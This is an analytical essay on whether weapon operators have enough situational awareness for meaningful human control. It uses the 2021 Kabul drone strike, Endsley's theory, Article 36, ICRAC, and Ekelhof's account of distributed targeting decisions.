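# Situational awareness and meaningful human control of weapons: do operators know enough to be in control?

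## What are situational awareness and meaningful human control?

Situational awareness means perceiving what is in one's surroundings, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. Meaningful human control is a standard for the use of weapons that requires human control over an attack to be substantial, not merely formal. Article 36, a British campaign group, named the standard in 2013 and has argued since that international law should require such control over individual attacks. Diplomats adopted the phrase in the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, partly because it can be understood without technical knowledge and partly because it is vague enough for governments that disagree to share.

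Situational awareness and meaningful human control both concern the person who fires the weapon. Article 36 argues that someone who presses a button when a computer prompts them, without understanding what will follow, does not control the weapon, and few people would disagree. A much harder case is a crew that watches for hours, follows its rules and still misreads the scene, as happened in a US drone strike in Kabul.

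### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and more than a hundred civilians at the airport. At a later press briefing, General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, described the US drone strike that followed the bombing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his people received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, and a white Toyota Corolla appeared in them repeatedly. On the morning of 29 August, as many as six MQ-9 Reaper drones were watching a compound that intelligence had tied to ISIS-K when a white Corolla pulled in at 8:52.

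The strike cell, the team in Qatar that carried out the strike, followed the car for eight hours. It watched men collect a bag, unload more bags and some jugs, and in the afternoon load the boot with what it believed were explosives. At 4:51 the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. The cell counted two adult men, one inside the car and one outside. It chose a single Hellfire missile fused to explode inside the vehicle and struck at 4:53, while the car was stationary, to reduce the danger to anyone nearby.

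The driver was Zamarai Ahmadi, a 43-year-old engineer for Nutrition and Education International, a US-based aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine other people. CIVIC, the Center for Civilians in Conflict, lists seven children aged two to sixteen among the dead.

The cell mostly followed procedure. McKenzie judged that it had reached "reasonable certainty" of an imminent threat and had acted within its rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may shoot. The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) reports no violation of law and a sincere belief in the threat, but also "execution errors", confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led that inquiry, blamed no single person and spoke of "an aggregate process breakdown", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime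 in Kabul drone strike* (2021). Kaufman and Liebermann's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports that the president of Ahmadi's organisation asked how there could be a mistake if no one had acted wrongly.

His question also applies to control. People chose this target, approved the strike and fired, so the attack was under human control throughout if control means only that a person decides. If the person must also know what they are deciding about, then whether this attack was under human control depends on how much knowledge is required, whose knowledge counts, and how anyone could check that they had it.

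### Endsley's three levels

The standard definition of situational awareness comes from Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studies how people work with complex machines. She proposed it in 1988 and built a theory around it in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). Her definition has three levels: perceiving the elements of an environment within some stretch of time and space, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their status into the near future. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* illustrates perception with a pilot reading altitude and heading. Comprehension means understanding from such readings what is happening, and projection means predicting what will happen if nobody acts.

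All three failed in Kabul, though not equally badly.

Perception failed in the final minutes. Said told reporters that the footage held evidence of a child about two minutes before launch and that the cell missed it completely. McKenzie more cautiously described a few partly obscured forms, briefly visible, moving in the compound. The Inspector General allows that investigators who already know children died will find such forms more easily than a crew under threat. Endsley treats attention and working memory as critical limits on what an operator can take in, and a crew watching a car has little of either left for the yard around it.

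The failure of comprehension was worse, because the cell saw the men, bags and jugs accurately and drew the wrong conclusion. An official told Schmitt (2021), in *Pentagon acknowledges Aug 29 drone strike in Afghanistan was a tragic mistake*, that the supposed explosives were most likely water bottles. The cell took a computer bag for a bomb because the airport bomber had carried one, and it took the man who walked up to the car for an accomplice. The building where the passengers unloaded their jugs housed the aid organisation's office, but at about the time they left it, a report arrived that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies somewhere in Kabul. The cell was right about the first compound but drew false conclusions from it about the car. McKenzie still held that the compound belonged to ISIS-K, which fired rockets from it less than a day later.

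The cell also predicted that the car could reach the airport boundary within moments and attack, and that the blast would harm no civilians. Both predictions were wrong. The missile probably ignited a propane tank just behind the car, and the cell then took the fireball as proof that the car had held explosives.

In Endsley's scheme, each level depends on the one below, so a person cannot understand something they have missed. The Kabul strike suggests that what people understand can also affect what they notice. Once the cell had decided that the car was a bomber's, it had less reason to search the courtyard for a family. That would be confirmation bias, which the Inspector General names as a cause. But the Air Force keeps the full report classified, so nobody outside can check when the bias began.

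More surveillance did not solve this problem either. McKenzie insisted that this "was not a rushed strike", but later in the same briefing he said that his forces had lacked the time to establish a "pattern of life", a record of who normally comes and goes. Both statements can be true, because operators can learn a lot about a car by following it for eight hours and still know very little about the household where it parks.

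### What there is to know

The operator is the person who releases, activates, supervises or can stop a weapon. The commander, who orders the attack, is usually someone else. For example, Major General Chris Donahue, who was in Kabul, authorised the strike that the cell in Qatar carried out. An operator carrying out someone else's order needs to know about the target and its surroundings, what the weapon will do, and what the commander wants. An operator can be well informed about one of these and ignorant of another.

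The Kabul cell understood that its commander wanted to protect the airport, and he shared its mistake about the car. It also understood its Hellfire missile fairly well, except for the effect of the propane tank. But it knew too little about the target and the people nearby, and skill with the missile could not make up for that.

Operators need to know what the commander wants because comprehension, in Endsley's sense, is relative to a goal. A fact matters because of what someone is trying to do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine on targeting, therefore starts with the commander's intent, a concise expression of the operation's purpose and intended end state. The intent comes with priorities, criteria for identifying targets, and a statement of who may approve what. An operator who knows the purpose can notice when a strike no longer serves it. For instance, a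 house that enemy troops have left may no longer be a military objective.

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. At activation, the user does not know which particular target it will strike, or exactly when and where. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, calls the user's position "cognitive distancing". The user then has to rely on knowledge of the weapon for much of what they would otherwise learn by seeing the target. Above all, they need to know the target profile, which is the sensor pattern, such as a heat shape or radar signal, that the weapon treats as a target.

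### How a target reaches the operator

Armed forces handle a target in a sequence of steps called the targeting cycle. *ATP 3-60*, the US Army's targeting manual, lists the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To find is to detect something that may be a target, to fix is to establish where and what it is, and to track is to keep it in view. The step called "target" covers choosing a weapon, checking for restrictions and getting approval. To engage is to fire, and to assess is to determine what the weapon did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use a similar name, the joint targeting cycle, for a larger planning process in six phases, which runs from the commander's objectives to combat assessment. The shorter sequence is part of its execution phase.

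Operators gain most of the understanding they need about a target at the fix step. A reservation by Italy in NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016) places positive identification at this step when a target comes up at short notice. Positive identification is the level of certainty that forces require before they treat a person or object as a lawful target. The Kabul cell tracked its target very well and chose the missile and the moment of impact carefully, but this care came after a bad fix and could not correct the error.

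The time available for the fix depends on the kind of targeting. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* defines targeting as deliberate when there is time to put the target into a plan, such as the order that assigns upcoming air missions. Dynamic targeting covers targets that are found too late for that or that planners did not select in time. The Air Force warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones, because planners can handle most moving targets deliberately if they have enough notice.

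Operators gain awareness very differently in deliberate and dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, analysts open a file on the target, collect intelligence and select aimpoints, and they may ask outside agencies to vet risky cases. A validation board or similar body then checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The operator receives this work and mainly has to notice whether it is out of date. In dynamic targeting, the operator's own team has to work out what is happening while the target moves. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same rigour in both, but concede that teams may not examine a dynamic target in as much detail before the strike. The Kabul strike was dynamic, and McKenzie expected later strikes in Afghanistan to allow more time and probably to meet a higher standard than reasonable certainty.

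### Aiming, approving, supervising

The operator's role varies with the weapon. In the most familiar one, the operator picks out the target and aims the weapon at it, as the Kabul cell did. The operator may be watching through a camera thousands of kilometres away, but the choice of target still starts with a person looking at it.

In another role, the operator approves a machine's proposal. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), published by the London defence institute RUSI, describes systems that make this role more common. Israeli forces "bank" targets before a conflict, in databases that use AI to track and update thousands of them. US forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System to host, manage and automate parts of their targeting work. An approver starts from the machine's conclusion, so their approval is little more than a formality unless they have another source of information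 or time to examine the machine's information.

In the remaining role, supervision with a veto, the machine selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. This arrangement suits defences against incoming missiles and shells, such as the Phalanx gun on US warships. Unlike an approver, whose inaction prevents a shot, a supervisor who is confused and does nothing allows one.

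Some weapons leave the operator no role after launch. Israel's Harpy NG can circle over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, with no need for anyone to intervene. Its user therefore has to gain any understanding of the attack before launch.

### Engagement and attack

An engagement is the application of force to one particular target, from the decision to fire until impact or abort. An attack may contain several engagements, though in Kabul it consisted of one. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence. The legal duties to verify targets, weigh civilian harm and take precautions apply to each attack. The duration of an attack and the area it covers therefore determine what the people responsible for it need to know.

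For autonomous weapons, Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the law requires enough control for the user to have "reasonable certainty" about the effects of an attack. McKenzie said the Kabul cell had reached "reasonable certainty" about a threat, and both uses of the phrase raise the same difficulty. If an honest belief is enough, the cell was in control. If the belief must also be true, every honest mistake is a loss of control, even one made by a soldier with a rifle at fifty metres, and the standard no longer distinguishes between weapons. A workable test has to fall between these and depend on whether the way the crew established the facts was likely to expose an error before they fired. The Inspector General's recommendations were of this kind: procedures against confirmation bias, wider sharing of situational awareness during a mission, and a review of how crews establish whether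 civilians are present.

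## What does Article 36 argue, and how much awareness does it demand?

Article 36 began with a much simpler case than the Kabul strike. Its November 2013 memorandum to diplomats in Geneva, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, describes a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, "without having any other information". No weapon fires until this person presses the button. If that were enough for human control, an army could leave every judgement about targets to a computer and employ someone only to press the button.

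Article 36 set out its demands for human control in its first paper on the subject, from April 2013. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, sort them under information, action and accountability. Under these demands, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been proposed as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects in that area. The operator must start the attack by a positive act, and the people who weighed the information and carried out the attack must answer for the results.

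### From information to awareness

Richard Moyes, the managing partner of Article 36, made the argument most fully in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016), a background paper for a UN meeting. It rests on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who only presses a fire button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", has no real control over the weapon. *Meaningful Human Control*, a companion paper that the political scientist Heather Roff wrote with Moyes, starts from the same two premises.

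The 2016 wording sets a higher standard than the 2013 example. The person in the memorandum has no information beyond the light, but even someone with a screen full of data can lack the clarity and awareness that the 2016 wording requires. The Kabul cell had pictures from as many as six drones and still did not understand what it was looking at.

Moyes then names four elements of control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that it responds as expected, seldom fails, fails safely when it does, and can be understood by its users. The user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. Human judgement and action must be timely, and it must be possible to intervene later. Finally, a framework of accountability should cover the commander and the people who make and maintain the weapon and supply the information.

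The demand for awareness comes mainly from the second element. The user should know which objects fit the weapon's target profile, how the weapon applies force (a large explosive warhead or a narrow projectile, for instance), and whether civilians are present. Moyes accepts that this knowledge may come from many people and machines, but insists that understanding of the outcome, the technology and the context must "coalesce" at some point where someone can make an informed judgement. A headquarters that held all the relevant reports would not meet this demand if nobody had put them together.

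He deliberately leaves open how much the user must know. He wants governments to negotiate what "meaningful" requires, and points out that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open. He prefers "meaningful" partly because it suggests human meaning rather than an administrative procedure.

### Testing the premises

The argument needs one more step than Moyes states. With that step added as premise 3, it runs as follows:

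1. It is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control.
2. Someone who fires on a computer's prompt, without clarity or awareness, exercises human control only in form.
3. Whatever makes force without human control unacceptable also makes force under merely formal control unacceptable.
4. Therefore the use of force by machines requires substantial human control, and awareness is part of it.

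Without premise 3, a government could accept the first two and reply that an ignorant button-presser is still better than nobody.

Hardly anyone rejects premise 1. In 2019 the Italian scholars Amoroso and Tamburrini noted in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council wanted to keep people involved to some extent. But the premise rules out very little. Article 36's illustration in 2013 was a weapon that roams freely and kills people without reporting to anyone, and the group did not expect any state to defend that. Someone launches or switches on every real weapon, and a government can always point to that person. The argument therefore depends mostly on the other two premises.

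Horowitz and Scharre criticise much of the campaigners' case but accept premise 2. They imagine a person in a room who presses a button whenever a bulb lights up, and they call human control over the weapon in that case "far from meaningful". It is easy to agree, because the person lacks three things at once: a view of the target, knowledge of what makes the bulb light up, and any grounds for refusing.

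This also makes the example a poor guide to what control requires. Suppose the presser still cannot see any target, but knows that the bulb lights up only when a missile is heading for their ship, on an open sea with no civilian traffic. Many people would now say that the presser has some control, because they know more about the system and the setting. Or suppose the presser watches the target on a perfect video feed, but an automatic switch will fire if they hesitate. They know all about the target but have no control, because the weapon will fire whether or not they press. So premise 2 is true, but ignorance of the particular target is only one possible reason.

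Article 36 seems to agree about the ship. In *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), it argues that forces can keep meaningful human control over missile defences, because users can understand what triggers the guns and decide where and for how long to operate them.

Whether premise 3 holds depends on why force without human control is wrong. Amoroso and Tamburrini collect three reasons: machines cannot comply with the law of war, there may be no one accountable for what they do, and leaving life-and-death decisions to them offends human dignity. If dignity is the reason, premise 3 seems to hold, because a person who merely passes on the machine's decision has not made the decision themselves.

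Accountability also supports it, though less obviously. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court could still blame a person who pressed the button without these, but that would be unfair, and a prosecutor would struggle to convict them.

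Moyes bases the legal reason for premise 3 on whom the law addresses. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol puts the duties to verify the target, choose the means and call off an attack on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". He takes these to be people, and people who know nothing cannot verify anything, however accurate their machine is. This argument is stronger than one based only on machine error, which would lose force as machines improve and would find no harm in someone pressing the button in ignorance when the machine is right. His reading establishes premise 3 for planners and commanders, but it is less clear that it covers an operator who only carries out their decision.

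The legal duties apply to each attack, not each engagement. Moyes also fears that as weapons act alone for longer and over wider areas, states will call ever larger operations a single attack. One judgement would then cover many events that nobody had considered separately, and the law would require less awareness of each even though nobody had amended it. This is why Article 36 asks for control over "individual attacks".

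### Awareness without power

The presser with the perfect video feed is an invented case, but *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in real institutions. Weapons are not their main concern; they write about AI decision systems in general, in healthcare and finance among other fields. They object that the phrase "human in the loop" covers two different arrangements.

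Being "in the loop" can mean being in a loop of information or a loop of control. A colleague copied into a message is in a loop of information, because they learn what is going on but normally nobody expects them to act. In a loop of control, what the controller learns changes what the system does. A robot's sensors, for example, send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors. Wilson and colleagues think that companies and officials benefit from the confusion between the two, because a person who only receives information sounds like a person who directs the outcome. They call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They advise looking at who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect.

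With weapons, the same person can pass from one loop to the other within seconds. An artillery crew controls its shell until it fires. If a drone then shows the crew a bus turning into the target street, the crew knows more than it did when it fired and can better explain what happened, but it can't stop the shell. Control therefore depends on what operators know while they can still change the outcome.

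In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) lists three things that a person supervising an autonomous machine needs: situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, such as a communication link. Moyes's third element, timely judgement with the potential for intervention, is a similar requirement. Without the time or the mechanism, a supervisor may know what is happening but be unable to intervene.

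### How much awareness is enough?

The most demanding proposal is in the *Technical statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014), from a group of researchers known as ICRAC. It lists what it calls minimum conditions for meaningful control. Whoever commands or carries out the attack needs "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", and must be able to notice and respond to changes since the planning stage. They must also take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely effects, and have a means of suspending or aborting the attack rapidly.

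In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, ICRAC's chair, Sharkey (2018), uses the psychological distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slow deliberation to explain why anyone would demand so much awareness. When people reason automatically, they build a coherent story from the evidence they have and don't look for what is missing. People loading muckrakes onto a truck can look like people loading rifles. A man firing a rifle can look like an enemy if the observer doesn't look around and see the wolf that is after his goats. In both cases, the missing fact would reverse the meaning of the other evidence, but the observer doesn't sense that anything is missing. The Kabul cell's misreading of the water jugs closely fits this pattern.

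The demand for "full" awareness is difficult to meet because nobody knows everything about a target area. If Sharkey is right about automatic reasoning, operators also cannot tell from their own confidence how much they are missing. Later versions did little to soften the demand. Sharkey requires full awareness at the moment when someone initiates a specific attack rather than throughout, though the operator must still react to changes. Asaro, speaking for ICRAC in 2019, asked for full awareness "for each and every attack".

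ICRAC's 2014 statement is also inconsistent. In it, ICRAC allows that guns such as the Phalanx may be acceptable against incoming shells and missiles, provided that people watch them constantly and can shut them down. But no one has time to deliberate about the nature of an incoming shell, so ICRAC's minimum, taken literally, excludes these guns.

In their report for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini, both members of the group, argue that any single standard of control for all weapons will be too strict or too lax. A rule strict enough for attacks in towns would ban the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. The Dutch government's approach, under which people exercise control when they plan an operation, is too lax when a weapon searches for new targets among civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that a person should choose the target by default, and that states should agree on exceptions based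 on the mission, the place and how the weapon works. A person might need only to approve the machine's choice where someone has confirmed that no civilians are present, as on the high seas or in a desert. A veto might be enough when defending a crewed site against missiles. They would ban outright the use of weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involvement after activation.

This seems a better way to set the threshold than ICRAC's, because it ties the demand for awareness to what could go wrong. However, the exception itself depends on awareness, because the operator or a colleague must already know that the desert is empty before the lower standard applies.

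Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist and ICRAC member, doubts that anyone could write the requirement down as a list of facts. The law of war obliges soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, but it has no definition of a civilian that a machine could apply. Suchman (2016) observes in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* that the First Additional Protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Soldiers have to work out how the rule applies to the people in front of them, and no further rule can fully specify how to do so. She calls this capacity situational awareness. The definition she borrows for it is wider than Endsley's and includes political, cultural, economic and demographic conditions as well as military ones.

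Suchman mainly aims to show that machines cannot interpret a situation. That argument relies on the state of AI in 2016, but her point about people does not. If awareness is the ability to interpret a situation, an operator can know every item on a checklist and still lack it. A Kabul analyst who knew how aid workers in the city fetch water and carry laptops might have read the same footage correctly. For Suchman, human control depends on whether someone can make a deliberate judgement about the lawfulness of the target.

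She says the judgement has become harder for human soldiers too, because their enemies seldom wear uniforms, military networks carry more noise along with more information, and automation leaves less time. If so, many attacks with ordinary weapons may also fail her standard, an awkward consequence that she partly acknowledges.

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, gives awareness a smaller role, as one of five elements of control. The others are weaponeering (matching the weapon to the target), control of the weapon's operating context, predictability and accountability. The five depend on one another. The user draws on awareness to choose a weapon and limit the context. Awareness and a limited context together allow the user to predict what will happen, and these four elements help to establish who is accountable.

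Kwik distinguishes three ways awareness fails. Users may not understand the system, because they are poorly trained or overrate what it can do. They may trust it too much, which is automation bias. Or they may know too little about the surroundings to intervene correctly. Each failure needs a different remedy. To recognise an aid worker, a crew may need a better camera rather than more training on how its missile works, but the camera will not help if the crew believes whatever the computer proposes.

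Kwik's scheme also helps explain why the missile-defence case seems acceptable. A user who operates the weapon only briefly, in a place with few civilians, has less to be aware of. Limits on place and time can therefore replace some knowledge of individual targets, but not all of it, because the user has to know something about the place to judge whether the limits are tight enough.

Article 36 uses the word "sufficient" without defining it. Moyes admits that nobody knows how much information about the context would be sufficient for an informed legal judgement. His example is a weapon sent against a group of fighting vehicles. If they stand in a small area that the commander knows, one judgement may cover them all, but the wider they spread, the less the commander knows about what else is there. He asks at what point the commander knows too little, and says that existing law does not settle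 this. In its 2024 submission, Article 36 still wanted users to "sufficiently" understand the weapon, evaluate the context and limit the area and duration of its use.

An operator can't tell from the word "sufficient" how much they need to know before firing, though a treaty can use general words that later practice makes more specific. Two honest officers could read the word, look at the same footage and disagree about whether they know enough to fire.

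### Would the operator have held fire?

Moral philosophy can make "sufficient" more precise. The Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven begin with John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, in which people control their actions when they can respond to reasons. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, divides this ability into two parts. Receptive agents recognise the reasons that bear on what they are doing, and reactive agents can act on those reasons. An operator who receives information but cannot act on it is receptive but not reactive, while one who only presses a button is neither.

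Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to systems of people and machines. Their "tracking" condition requires such a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains this condition as covariation, meaning that when the controllers' reasons change, the system's behaviour should be able to change with them.

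A practical test follows from this. One of the strongest reasons not to fire is that the target is the wrong one, and an operator whose conduct tracks that reason will act differently when the target is wrong. The test is whether the operator, with the same crew, sensors, procedures and time, would have acted differently if the lawful target had been replaced by an unlawful one that could plausibly have been there.

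The person with the light bulb fails, because they would press in either case. A soldier who can see a man's hands and face at fifty metres will usually pass, because they would lower the rifle if they recognised a farmer. The soldier can make one honest mistake and still pass, because the test covers the range of wrong targets they might plausibly meet, not just the one they misjudged. The open sea has few plausible wrong targets, so an operator there can pass while knowing little about each object on the radar. But if airliners fly over it, the operator needs a way to recognise them.

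The Kabul cell does worse. An innocent driver with ordinary cargo was about the most plausible wrong target in the city, and the cell struck one after following him for eight hours. It might well have held fire if children had been in plain view throughout, because it made some effort to strike when it thought nobody else was near. Its conduct therefore tracked some reasons for holding fire, but not the most important one, which was that the driver was innocent.

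The test is meaningful only if it varies the facts rather than the operator's beliefs. Critics have found the tracking condition ambiguous on this point. As *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* explains, its defenders define tracking by motivating reasons, which are mental states, but derive responsibility from normative reasons, which are facts. The Kabul cell would surely have held fire if it had believed Ahmadi was an aid worker, as would almost any crew, so it is more revealing to ask whether the cell could have learned in time that he was one.

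Kozlovski raises a different problem, which is that reasons do not always favour one course of action, even when someone knows all of them. Military advantage and civilian lives have no common measure, so two careful commanders with identical information might decide differently about a strike that will probably kill a bystander. A commander whose decision stays the same when the estimated harm rises slightly may therefore still be in control. The test works best when a single fact decides the matter, such as the fact that the supposed bomber is a civilian.

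Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their tracking condition to the whole system, not only the operator, and argue that machines with more autonomy can remain under human control. A machine that reliably avoided attacking unlawful targets might therefore satisfy tracking even if its operator were poorly informed, although their separate "tracing" condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Moyes would reject this. He calls the idea that programming can take over the legal judgement "an abrogation of human legal agency". Using the test means accepting Moyes's view on this point, because the test depends on what the operator would have done.

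### Catapults, torpedoes and missiles

Horowitz and Scharre object that hardly any soldier in history has had the awareness that ICRAC demands. People have used weapons without a perfect, real-time picture of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and nobody could call back a stone after slinging it. A modern pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. The crews of ships and submarines depend heavily on computers to find and identify targets for their torpedoes and cruise missiles. Artillery, which Horowitz and Scharre do not discuss, is a more familiar example, since its crews routinely fire at places they cannot see.

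They conclude that states will not adopt a definition of control that outlaws weapons they have long used without controversy. They also conclude that if meaningful control has almost never existed in war, its absence cannot explain what is new or troubling about autonomous weapons. The first conclusion is plausible as a prediction, but it does not show that the standard is wrong. The second is more damaging to ICRAC, because ICRAC's purpose was to say what autonomy would take away.

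Article 36 answered the appeal to existing practice before Horowitz and Scharre made it. In its 2013 memorandum, it asks states to explain in detail how they control the weapons they already own, including shells that search an area for the heat of a military engine and might strike a school bus instead. If a state cannot explain how a commander controls such a shell, owning it does not justify a new weapon. Article 36 adds that claims by producers or users about what is technically feasible should not decide what is acceptable. The history of landmines supports this reply, since armies laid anti-personnel mines for decades before most states agreed to ban them in 1997.

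A weapon's long use therefore does not make it acceptable. But the reply does not address the conceptual point, and a better response to that is that operators can know a good deal about targets they cannot see. A submarine captain may never see a ship, yet know from sonar, intelligence and its course that it is an enemy warship with no other vessel nearby. The captain would probably hold fire if the sonar indicated a ferry. History is a reason not to require full awareness, but it does not show that operators can be ignorant of their targets and still be in control.

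Horowitz and Scharre are closer to Article 36 on how much awareness operators need than their criticism suggests. They reject ICRAC's "full" standard and prefer the "adequate" information of Article 36's first paper. In their account, meaningful control has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful; and they are properly trained with a properly tested weapon.

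Their "sufficient" is more definite than Article 36's because they say what the information is for, but they qualify it with "given what they know". The Kabul cell judged its strike lawful given what it knew, and the Inspector General found no violation of law. The cell therefore met the standard if operators need only judge lawfulness on the information they happen to have, though not if they must have enough information to ensure it. The weaker reading gives operators no reason to find out more.

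Horowitz and Scharre derive their components from a survey of how forces use weapons today, and they say that no one in their examples merely presses a button when a light blinks. In its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), CNAS also presented the components as a description of current practice and left open whether states needed the concept of meaningful human control. But the survey describes how pilots, ships' crews and supervisors are meant to make decisions, and does not measure what any of them knew when they fired.

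## Must the awareness be the operator's own?

Operators learn much of what they know about a target from other people, and some never see it at all. Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch legal scholar, built a criticism of meaningful human control on this fact. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law blog, she follows an F-16 pilot through a typical bombing mission, rather than a historical one, to find out what the pilot decides. Her account reflects how practitioners describe the work, since she spoke to more than fifty of them and attended targeting courses and military exercises.

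### An F-16 above the clouds

The pilot has to attack a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that use satellite signals to steer themselves to a set of coordinates. It is night, with thick cloud and heavy rain. Planners chose the target well in advance, which makes this deliberate targeting. Before take-off, the pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the points to hit, a recommended number and type of bombs, and an estimate of the harm to civilians. The estimate is low as long as the pilot takes the precautions the planners set.

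The pilot then works through the targeting cycle:

| Step | What the pilot knows and does | What other people decide | What the machines compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Knows the location from the package and flies towards it | Planners have supplied the coordinates | The aircraft's position and route |
| Fix | Cannot see the compound, so trusts the briefing | The headquarters has confirmed a military target | The aircraft's position, in place of a view of the target |
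| Track | Has little to do, because the compound does not move | Nothing new | The aircraft's position |
| Target | Loads the coordinates and the course, angle and speed of impact | Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have judged the law and the risk to civilians | Nothing that bears on the choice of target |
| Engage | Presses the release switch once in range | Commanders have settled whether the pilot must ask first | The best moment to release, then the bomb's path |
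| Assess | Reports what little is visible | Others may have to gather more evidence | Nothing that shows who was in the compound |

An operator normally gains most of their understanding of a target at the fix step, but this pilot learns nothing new there. The pilot also doesn't assess whether the strike is legal at the target step, because headquarters did so before take-off. When headquarters expects little harm to civilians, it may also let the pilot strike without calling for approval. Near the compound, the computer suggests when to release the bombs and the pilot presses the switch.

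Pilots may know even less on dynamic missions. Some take off knowing only which area to patrol and when. The message that later assigns them a target can be so short that they never learn what kind of target it is.

### Did the pilot decide?

Ekelhof compares the pilot to Article 36's example of a person who presses "fire" when a computer prompts them. She writes that releasing the weapon could be seen as falling short of an informed and conscious decision, but could also qualify as one because the pilot expects a particular weapon to have a particular effect on a known target. This more generous reading assumes that the briefing contained enough information to ensure that the strike was lawful.

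The generous reading is convincing about what the pilot knows. People learn most of what they know from others, and a good briefing can teach a pilot more about a compound than a glimpse of its roofs would. The pilot also understands that the prompt means the aircraft is in a good position to release, and doesn't mistake it for a judgement about the target.

However, the pilot cannot tell whether the briefing is wrong. If the planners had mistaken a hospital for a barracks, the pilot would notice nothing different and would still drop the bombs. The pilot alone therefore fails the test of whether an operator would hold fire if the target were unlawful. The pilot and the headquarters together might pass it, if the headquarters checks its targets well enough to catch such a mistake.

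Ekelhof doesn't choose between the readings. She suspects that asking about the pilot's control is "the wrong question" and would rather ask whether the military organisation can ensure control over its critical targeting decisions.

### Distributed control

Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed among many people, and sometimes machines, across the whole targeting cycle. Discussions of meaningful human control usually assume one ultimate decision, the moment when someone pulls the trigger, but she found no such moment in the practice she studied. Some people set objectives, others develop and approve targets, estimate civilian harm or match weapons to targets, and the pilot flies the aircraft. Several of the most important decisions come before anyone has thought about a weapon, since a headquarters can approve a target before knowing how it will attack it.

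She would keep meaningful human control as a threshold for acceptable conduct, provided states apply it to this whole process. She also warns that a treaty based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law. In the journal version of the argument, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) complains that diplomats have united behind a concept whose meaning nobody knows.

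The legal duty to verify a target can be divided in the same way. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) separates it into four elements: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the law permits an attack on such a target, and singling out the actual person or object. In Ekelhof's mission, intelligence staff would gather and assess the information, the commander and legal advisers would decide whether the law permits the attack, and the planners would single out the compound by its coordinates. The pilot contributes to none of the four elements. The strike can still be lawful, but the pilot cannot be the one who guarantees that it is.

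Ekelhof's opponents disagree with her less than she suggests. Article 36 never required the operator to collect every fact personally. A co-author of early papers on meaningful human control, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes human control as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war, and thinks it right to look "beyond limited engagements". Both sides therefore accept that many people contribute to control, but they disagree about whether those contributions amount to control when the person who releases the weapon knows little.

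### Can a team be aware?

If control can be spread over many people, perhaps awareness can too. Neville Stanton, a British ergonomics researcher, and his colleagues proposed a theory of this kind in *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (2006). Endsley's three levels describe one person's awareness, whereas Stanton and colleagues treat awareness as a property of the whole system, including its equipment. Each member holds the part that their task requires. Two members may understand the same scene differently without harm if their views are compatible.

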